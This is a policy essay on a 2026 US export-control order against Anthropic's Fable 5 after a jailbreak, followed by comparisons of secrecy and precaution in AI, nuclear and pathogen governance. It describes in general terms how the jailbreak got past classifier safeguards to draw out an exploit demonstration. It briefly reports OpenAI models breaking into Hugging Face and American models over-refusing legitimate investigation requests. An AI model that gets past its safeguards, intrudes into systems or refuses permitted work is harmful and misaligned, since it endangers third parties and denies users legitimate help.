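Much of the public story comes from anonymous sources. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". In this account, the company brushed off the first warnings and told callers that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and unreachable. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said the first call included no details, only a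 request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Two people have defended the order under their own names. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, called the issue serious but easy to resolve, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

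Anthropic's side says the company never refused to fix a flaw, while Michael says it refused to withdraw the model. Both claims can be true. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, fits this reading. The company disagreed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

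The most serious allegation has the weakest support. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this claim comes from a single source. Anthropic said that officials had never mentioned the claim, and that the company blocks access from inside China. If the suspicion was correct, it would explain why the government acted so hastily and why it chose a regulation about military intelligence.

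Earlier conflict between the government and Anthropic makes the motive for the June order harder to judge. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. There is no direct evidence that this dispute led to the June order, but because the department gave no reasons for the order, it had no good way to rebut suspicions that it did.

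### What the jailbreak exposed

Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more dangerous model. Anthropic gives a much milder account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that the technique led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. All eight other models the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

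Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it had tested, whereas Kessler told Congress only that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts had a high opinion of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order, though they may have formed it after 12 June.

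The disagreement is partly about a safety margin. Fable 5's classifiers are designed to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one is less likely to slip through. Suppose they rate each request from 0 to 100 and block everything above 40, although real danger begins at about 70. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak was like getting an answer to a request rated 50, which the classifiers should have blocked but which falls short of real danger.

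Using up part of a safety margin is a good reason to investigate but, by itself, a weak reason for a recall. The officials' best reply is that nobody could know on the first day whether the same technique would also work at 80. Before release, testers, including some from the US government, had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. That result made a disaster less likely but didn't rule one out.

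### Does it matter what other models can do?

Hoefer distinguishes two ways of deciding when to control a model. A government can ask how much the model adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence depends on the first approach. Hoefer thinks the second is stronger than critics allow, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may come too late. The second approach is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to keep track of every model in the world.

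The choice can greatly change the value of an order. Suppose a shutdown costs users and the company $500 million, and the attack it is meant to prevent would cost $20 billion. If the shutdown is certain to prevent the attack, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 2.5%. If nine out of ten attackers would switch to another model, that chance has to be above 25%.

The argument about abilities that spread is also weaker for Fable 5 than for an open-weight model, because Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off. An attack could still happen before the shutdown, and a rival could still train a copy on the model's answers. Those dangers could justify a short suspension while testers measured how far the jailbreak went, but they are a much weaker reason for keeping the model offline after the tests showed that the jailbreak added little.

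### How the order does on the four tests

The tests for telling precautionary measures from exceptional ones concern reasons, legal basis, review and an end date. A useful comparison is a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced five months later in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule restricts the remote use of advanced chips, for instance by Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries.

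| Test | Letter to Anthropic, June | Rule on remote access to chips, November |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | None at the time | BIS published the rule and its purpose |
| Legal basis | An existing law, read in a new way and applied to one company | The same law, also read in a new way, but applied generally |
| Review | No interagency review first; a lawsuit and questions from Congress afterwards | Written by the Treasury and the National Security Council; 60 days of public comment after publication |
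| End date | "Until further notice" | None, but BIS would have to change the rule in public |

The June order clearly does not give adequate reasons. Its legal basis may be better than that of the minister's order in the water case, since Lutnick relied on an existing statute and regulation. But a company reading them on 11 June could not have worked out that they applied to a chatbot.

A company can challenge the controls in court, as the customer did. But the 2018 law exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that they judged the evidence badly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes slightly too far in arguing that a company has no recourse because the government needn't publish its reasoning.

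The order had no expiry date, and officials described two different conditions for ending it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed official described a condition that Anthropic had almost no control over: the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

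The letter was therefore an exceptional measure, but milder than the minister's order. Anthropic could tell its customers about it within hours and dispute it publicly, and the controls ended after 18 days.

### What the government got

The clearest technical result was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more of users' harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic therefore widened its safety margin again to stop behaviour that it considered low-risk.

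Lutnick also wrote, in a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the department may reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change, a condition broad enough to cover almost anything.

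Anthropic published its own commitments on the same day. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quickly report serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of these commitments continued work begun nearly two years earlier, so the order probably did more to speed up the cooperation than to start it.

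The most useful product may be a scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first. With an agreed scale, the two sides would have had something more specific to argue about than whether the problem was "narrow".

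The order probably did little to harden government systems. Eighteen days is a short time for such repairs, and cyber defenders lacked Mythos 5 for the first 14, though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### What it cost users and American companies

Customers lost Fable 5 with almost no warning, and those who had built products on it had to switch to something else. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order also meant that companies now had to consider whether compliance required a way to check the nationality of everyone who uses an AI tool, including their own staff.

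The longer-term harm is harder to measure. Some European legislators called Washington's power to withdraw models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order had made the government's programme for promoting American AI exports irrelevant, because it showed that the government would abruptly withdraw the best models from all foreign use.

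Five senators made a similar point in a US Senate letter (2026), warning that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but the rise could have had other causes and doesn't show that customers switched. Their other example is more concrete, though it concerns strict safeguards rather than the order. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests.

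### OpenAI's release and the next order

On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only as a preview for government-approved partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Altman wrote that the process wasn't quite "optimal".

OpenAI complied with the request without a letter from Lutnick because it had just seen what happened to its competitor. An informal request is even harder to review than a private letter, because there may be no document for a court or legislature to examine. The senators therefore asked which legal authority the administration relies on when it asks a company to change a model and mentions export controls as the alternative. They also asked what notice and appeal process a company would have.

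The administration had deliberately avoided a licensing system in its voluntary order of 2 June. After the Fable case, Kessler told Congress that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No law required his approval. Anthropic's experience gives other developers a mixed lesson about cooperating, since it had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before release and still received the export control order three days after release.

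Kessler described the controls as a step towards objective standards, and when asked whether the administration would publish rules for the whole industry, he replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). BIS already had one published control on the weights of AI models, a Biden-era rule from which developers could tell in advance which models were covered. However, the administration never enforced that rule, and BIS formally removed it in November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

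Michael, also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line when they do not cooperate with the government (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). In early November he promised that within a week or two the task force would publish all the laws that apply to AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

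A list of laws would help developers, but they still wouldn't know what counts as failing to cooperate. A developer can test whether its model crosses a capability threshold and add safeguards before it does, but it can't run a test for cooperation. Whether a company passes could depend on how quickly it answers officials or whether it argues with them, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

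## How do secrecy and other exceptional measures compare with precaution?

Secrecy can support precaution or replace it, depending on what is hidden and who can still check it. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic gave no reasons, which made it hard to challenge. Anthropic keeps secrets too, including the weights of the models the letter concerned, and few officials would want it to publish those.

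### Five kinds of secrecy

| What is secret | Example | Does ordinary precaution need it? | Who can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained parameters of Fable 5 | Yes | Outside teams that try to steal them |
| Dangerous details | How to exploit an unpatched flaw | Yes, usually for a limited time | People with a legitimate need for the details |
| Parts of a safety report | A known weak point in a filter | Yes, sparingly | Auditors and regulators who read the full text |
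| A field of research | Hydrogen bomb design | Rarely | Officials with clearance, and sometimes judges |
| The reasons for an order | The June letter | No, beyond a short delay | Perhaps a judge, often nobody |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for a model's weights, because many other precautions stop working once someone else has a copy. It prevents some outside research into how the model works, but the public can judge the company's decisions without seeing the weights.

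Withholding dangerous details is just as ordinary if the secrecy ends or has exceptions. Software companies do this when they hold back the details of a flaw for 45 days after a patch. In 2025, Microsoft's scientists published a study of redesigned proteins that evaded DNA screening, but left the riskiest data with a non-profit organisation that decides who may access them.

Redaction is easier to abuse, because readers can't tell whether a blacked-out line hides a danger or an embarrassment. California's SB 53 lets developers redact for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many safety details should stay confidential, but want independent auditors to have deep access to non-public information.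 The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full one. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

Such auditing is still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and describe the lowest as the best of current practice. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet.

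When information is classified, the company no longer decides whether to disclose it, and disclosing it can be a crime. Under the executive order that governs most US classification, an official must determine that disclosure would damage national security, and may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But only people with clearance can check whether the official followed these rules.

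Precautionary measures need published reasons before long. Explaining in the June letter how the jailbreak worked might have helped attackers. But the department could have told Anthropic's customers a good deal, while revealing almost nothing to attackers, by announcing that someone had got around the safeguards, how serious it thought this was, and what would end the order.

### What 25 American texts can show

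Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for the difference between threat and risk in the language of American institutions. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the press. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often each one appeared. Two official texts show the contrast best:

| Share of all codings in the text | President Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 report |
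|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

"Regulation" is almost 13 times as common as "militarization" in the order, but about a third as common in the commission's report.

Part of this contrast comes from the purpose of each document. An order that tells agencies to write rules is bound to discuss regulation, and Congress set up the commission to study national security. The texts also date from different presidencies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspect the president matters as well as the institution, since most of the threat-oriented government texts came from Trump's first term, but they call the evidence inconclusive. One of Trump's orders, from 2020, mostly didn't fit the pattern.

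A small, hand-picked set of texts can show that both ways of speaking exist within one government and what each looks like, but not how common they are among American officials or what causes them. The article also doesn't report whether a second person would have tagged the passages the same way.

The language of a measure also does not determine its legal form. Biden's order is the study's main example of risk language, but its authority to require developers to report on large training runs came from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. The order was also easy to undo, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

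### The case for a government project

Ordinary procedure handles some dangers badly. Writing a rule takes months, while a new model can suddenly introduce a dangerous ability. Explaining a weakness publicly also reveals it to rivals. And nobody can recall stolen weights or a published recipe for a virus, so a later court ruling in the government's favor can't undo the damage.

Because of such problems, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) by 2027 or 2028, much as it had built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure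 site.

He thinks theft alone would almost justify the project. A company probably can't hold out against a foreign intelligence service that makes its weights the top target. Holding out would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres, some of which only a government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the result of a year's work on how to set up and secure such a project, states that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, but the incentive to spy is obvious.

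Aschenbrenner also thinks it reckless to leave such power with a chief executive, who might become able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have a much longer record of checking power than any company's board. A single project with a clear lead could also delay a training run by three months to make a system safer, while competing companies would be tempted to keep racing. He fears regulation would be too slow in a year when the situation changes every week.

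Later events support the point about competition, since four leading companies have weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. The forecast could still prove right or wrong. By early December 2026, six companies had agreed with the White House on outside auditors and internal safety teams, which is far less than a merger.

Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat all the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. The history supports him, because the secrecy kept information from the Manhattan Project's overseers better than from its rivals. Even as vice-president, Harry Truman didn't know what the project was for. He learned only after he became president in April 1945, by which time Soviet spies inside it had been reporting to Moscow for years.

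Staffing would be another problem. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball notes that up to half of the research staff at frontier companies are foreigners, and he doubts that a new Manhattan Project could employ them. The June letter caused the same problem on a small scale when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's own models. A government project would also need its own safeguards, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven.

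### Why rivals fail to protect each other

The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states so often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity. Its abstract, which appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, describes two competing accounts, one in which humanity needs protection and one in which the nation does. No world government can act for humanity, so the great powers determine which account prevails. If they fear each other more than the shared danger, they put national power first.

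Sears names three influences on the outcome: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the interested groups within each country are, and what the leaders believe. His first case is the attempt to control atomic energy after the Second World War. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once international controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and by the end of the year the plan had failed.

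His second case, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, is more encouraging. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use it to show that national and common security can coincide. The United States had already ended its programme, partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and this made the world safer. In the same way, a government that makes AI companies protect their model weights from China also protects those weights from criminals. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. Agreement between rivals therefore isn't enough if they can't check on each other.

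Sears's third case, AI, was still unfolding when he wrote. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds existing explanations of the failures unconvincing and looks to how people think about time, since a warning of extinction treats humanity's future as something that may end. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies Sears's ideas to nuclear disarmament and calls for better relations between the great powers. The ozone treaty suggests that rivals don't always need a shared emergency to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined it during the Cold War, and it relied on ordinary targets and regular reviews.

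The researcher Gideon Futerman used Sears's theory to criticise Aschenbrenner. He argues that Aschenbrenner presents the government project as a forecast while helping to bring it about, because officials who believe that a race is inevitable will start one. Futerman also doubts that a government in the lead would use its lead for safety. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb. In the late 1950s, American politicians feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was ahead.

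His strongest objection, which follows from Aschenbrenner's own assumptions, is that the project might cause the war it was meant to win. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a rival that saw it coming would have a reason to attack the data centres first.

Futerman prefers a moratorium that the great powers agree on, but there are few examples of such moratoriums succeeding. Someone who doubts that China and the United States will agree soon still has to prevent theft in the meantime. Futerman accepts the need for better security but thinks ordinary politics can provide it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who also prefer the language of risk, thank him for comments on their drafts, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.

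### Nuclear secrets and The Progressive

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", which means it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government doesn't have to show that an official ever classified the information or that anybody leaked it.

In 1979 a small magazine, The Progressive, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the magazine rejected the government's offer to rewrite the article, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication.

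The court's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) sets out the test for a longer ban. The government had to be reasonably likely to win its case and to suffer irreparable harm without the ban, and the judge had to consider the public interest and the harm to each side. Judge Warren granted the ban on 26 March. He reasoned, as quoted in a guide to free speech law published by the university MTSU, that a mistake against the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, but a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

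This comparison resembles the strong precautionary principle, because it depends on the size of each mistake but not its probability. It also leaves out whether someone building a bomb could find the information elsewhere, the same question Anthropic raised about the Fable 5 jailbreak.

A researcher found a report with sensitive details about hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, and in September a newspaper printed a letter that described much of what Morland had worked out. According to EBSCO, the government dropped the case because the information had already appeared elsewhere. The Progressive published the article in November, after a ban that had lasted more than six months.

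A "born secret" rule would be harder to maintain for AI. Thousands of engineers use the techniques behind frontier models, whereas few businesses need to know how a hydrogen bomb works. Under such a rule, a researcher who found a better training method at home couldn't lawfully discuss it with the colleague most likely to notice a danger. Still, the nuclear law allowed judicial review and public debate, which a secret order might not.

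### The dispute over H5N1 flu research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. That December a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

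The board could only advise, but the journals held the papers back. Meanwhile, officials looked for a way to send the missing details to scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in poultry. Nobody found a workable system in time. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board considered revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

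The Dutch government had also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and got the licence within days. Governments were stretching export controls to cover information 14 years before the order about Fable 5.

Ordinary procedure worked fairly well in this dispute, since the board gave reasons, heard new arguments and reversed itself within four months. But the board had no good choices by the time it reviewed the work, because the teams had already made the viruses and many people had seen the results. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy for identifying such risks earlier in federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The equivalent for AI is to assess a model before training it and to decide in advance who may see which results.

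### Speed, errors and outside checks

| | Exceptional measures | Precautionary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days | Months to write a rule, but sometimes hours to apply it |
| Correction of errors | Often depends on the officials who made them | Anyone affected can point them out, though bad rules can last for years |
| Accountability | To a few people with clearance | To courts, legislatures and the public |
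| Outside review | Late, partial or behind closed doors | Possible from the start, if reviewers get enough access |
| International cooperation | Can work between close allies but alarms rivals | Other countries can read and copy the rules, but may not trust each other to follow them |

Speed is the best argument for exceptional measures, but ordinary rules can also be fast if they are written in advance. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator used an existing power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the model's second fatal crash, and published its reasons. The delay came from waiting for more evidence, not from the procedure. China's regulator had grounded the aircraft the day after the crash.

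Prompt review makes fast action easier to justify. Suppose an official hears that a model is dangerous and can either switch it off now or investigate for 30 days first. If the alarm is true, waiting costs $20 million a day, or $600 million in total. If it is false, a shutdown costs $10 million a day until somebody reverses it. With a review after 14 days, a false alarm costs $140 million, so acting at once is better if the alarm has at least a 19% chance of being true. If the mistake lasts 180 days, it costs $1.8 billion, and the alarm needs at least a 75% chance of being true to justify acting at once.

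Secret review is much weaker than public review. From 2006, a US court that sits in secret approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The programme survived for seven years although judges and some members of Congress knew about it. Within two years of Edward Snowden's leak in 2013, an appeals court had ruled that the programme went beyond the law, and Congress had voted to end it. Openness doesn't guarantee quick correction, though, as the FDA was long reluctant to approve new uses of food irradiation even though its reluctance was public.

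Secrecy can undermine cooperation even between allies. Aschenbrenner offers the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb, as a model for an alliance on superintelligence. But most members of Congress didn't know about the pact when they passed a law in 1946 that cut Britain off from American nuclear research.

Withholding information can also discourage other countries from sharing theirs. The flu experiments used genetic material from viruses found in Indonesia and Vietnam. Indonesia had stopped sharing samples in 2007, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines it couldn't afford. If the journals had withheld the results from the countries that supplied the viruses, those countries would have had another reason not to share samples.

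### When precaution leads to exceptional measures

Some critics think precaution has many of the same dangers. In *Governing Terrorism through Risk*, Aradau and van Munster (2007) found four ideas in the response to the 11 September 2001 attacks that also appear in strong versions of the precautionary principle: no risk is acceptable, officials should plan for the worst case, the suspect bears the burden of proof, and the damage would be serious and irreversible.

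On this account, surveillance spread to the whole population because officials couldn't tell who might be a terrorist. No amount of surveillance removes that uncertainty, so each failure becomes a reason for more surveillance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on this work to warn that risk-based policy can make insecurity seem permanent and lead people to police themselves. Aradau and van Munster add that precaution favours quick decisions by officials over slow legal procedures, though its defenders expect the opposite.

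Strong precaution helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) compares the US security strategy of 2002 with environmental texts and finds nearly the same reasoning, including the claim that waiting for proof would mean waiting too long. Before the invasion, the American and British governments demanded that Saddam Hussein prove he had no weapons of mass destruction. He could not prove this, just as a developer could not prove that its model will never help a saboteur. Investigators later found no such weapons, so the invasion looked like a very harmful false alarm.

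The economist Olivier Godard objected that the war doesn't fit careful versions of the principle, such as the European Commission's, which require scientific evaluation and proportionate measures. Stern and Wiener reply that it does fit the more aggressive versions. Both points are sound, and together they are good reason to reject the aggressive versions for AI too. Stern and Wiener also propose that a White House office examine the likely side effects of counterterrorism measures, as one already does for health and environmental rules. A similar check on the June order could have compared the danger of the jailbreak with the harm of shutting out every foreign user.

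Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn about governments combining the logic of threats with that of risks. If officials treat every lasting risk to humanity as a threat, they can claim emergency powers with no end date. Hobson and Corry direct this warning at Sears, who wanted security policy to protect humanity as a whole. They also ask who would speak for humanity, since the most powerful states might present their own interests as everyone's.

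With AI, this could happen as dangerous abilities become easier to acquire and a government has to watch more people to control them. Suppose it monitors 10 million users to find 10 saboteurs, and its system detects nine of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. The system would then raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in a thousand of the people it flags would be a saboteur. That error rate may be tolerable if the system only blocks a request, but it would be indefensible if a flag were grounds for an arrest.

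Precaution is therefore safest when it applies to things instead of people. Disconnecting a pump from the internet doesn't make anyone a suspect, and a company can fairly bear the burden of proof for a product it wants to sell. After 2001 Britain put something close to that burden on people when it held foreign terrorism suspects without trial, many of them in Belmarsh prison. The detentions rested on a published law that judges could examine, and in December 2004 Britain's highest court ruled by eight to one that the detentions violated human rights. Three months later Parliament replaced them with orders that restricted suspects' movements and contacts.
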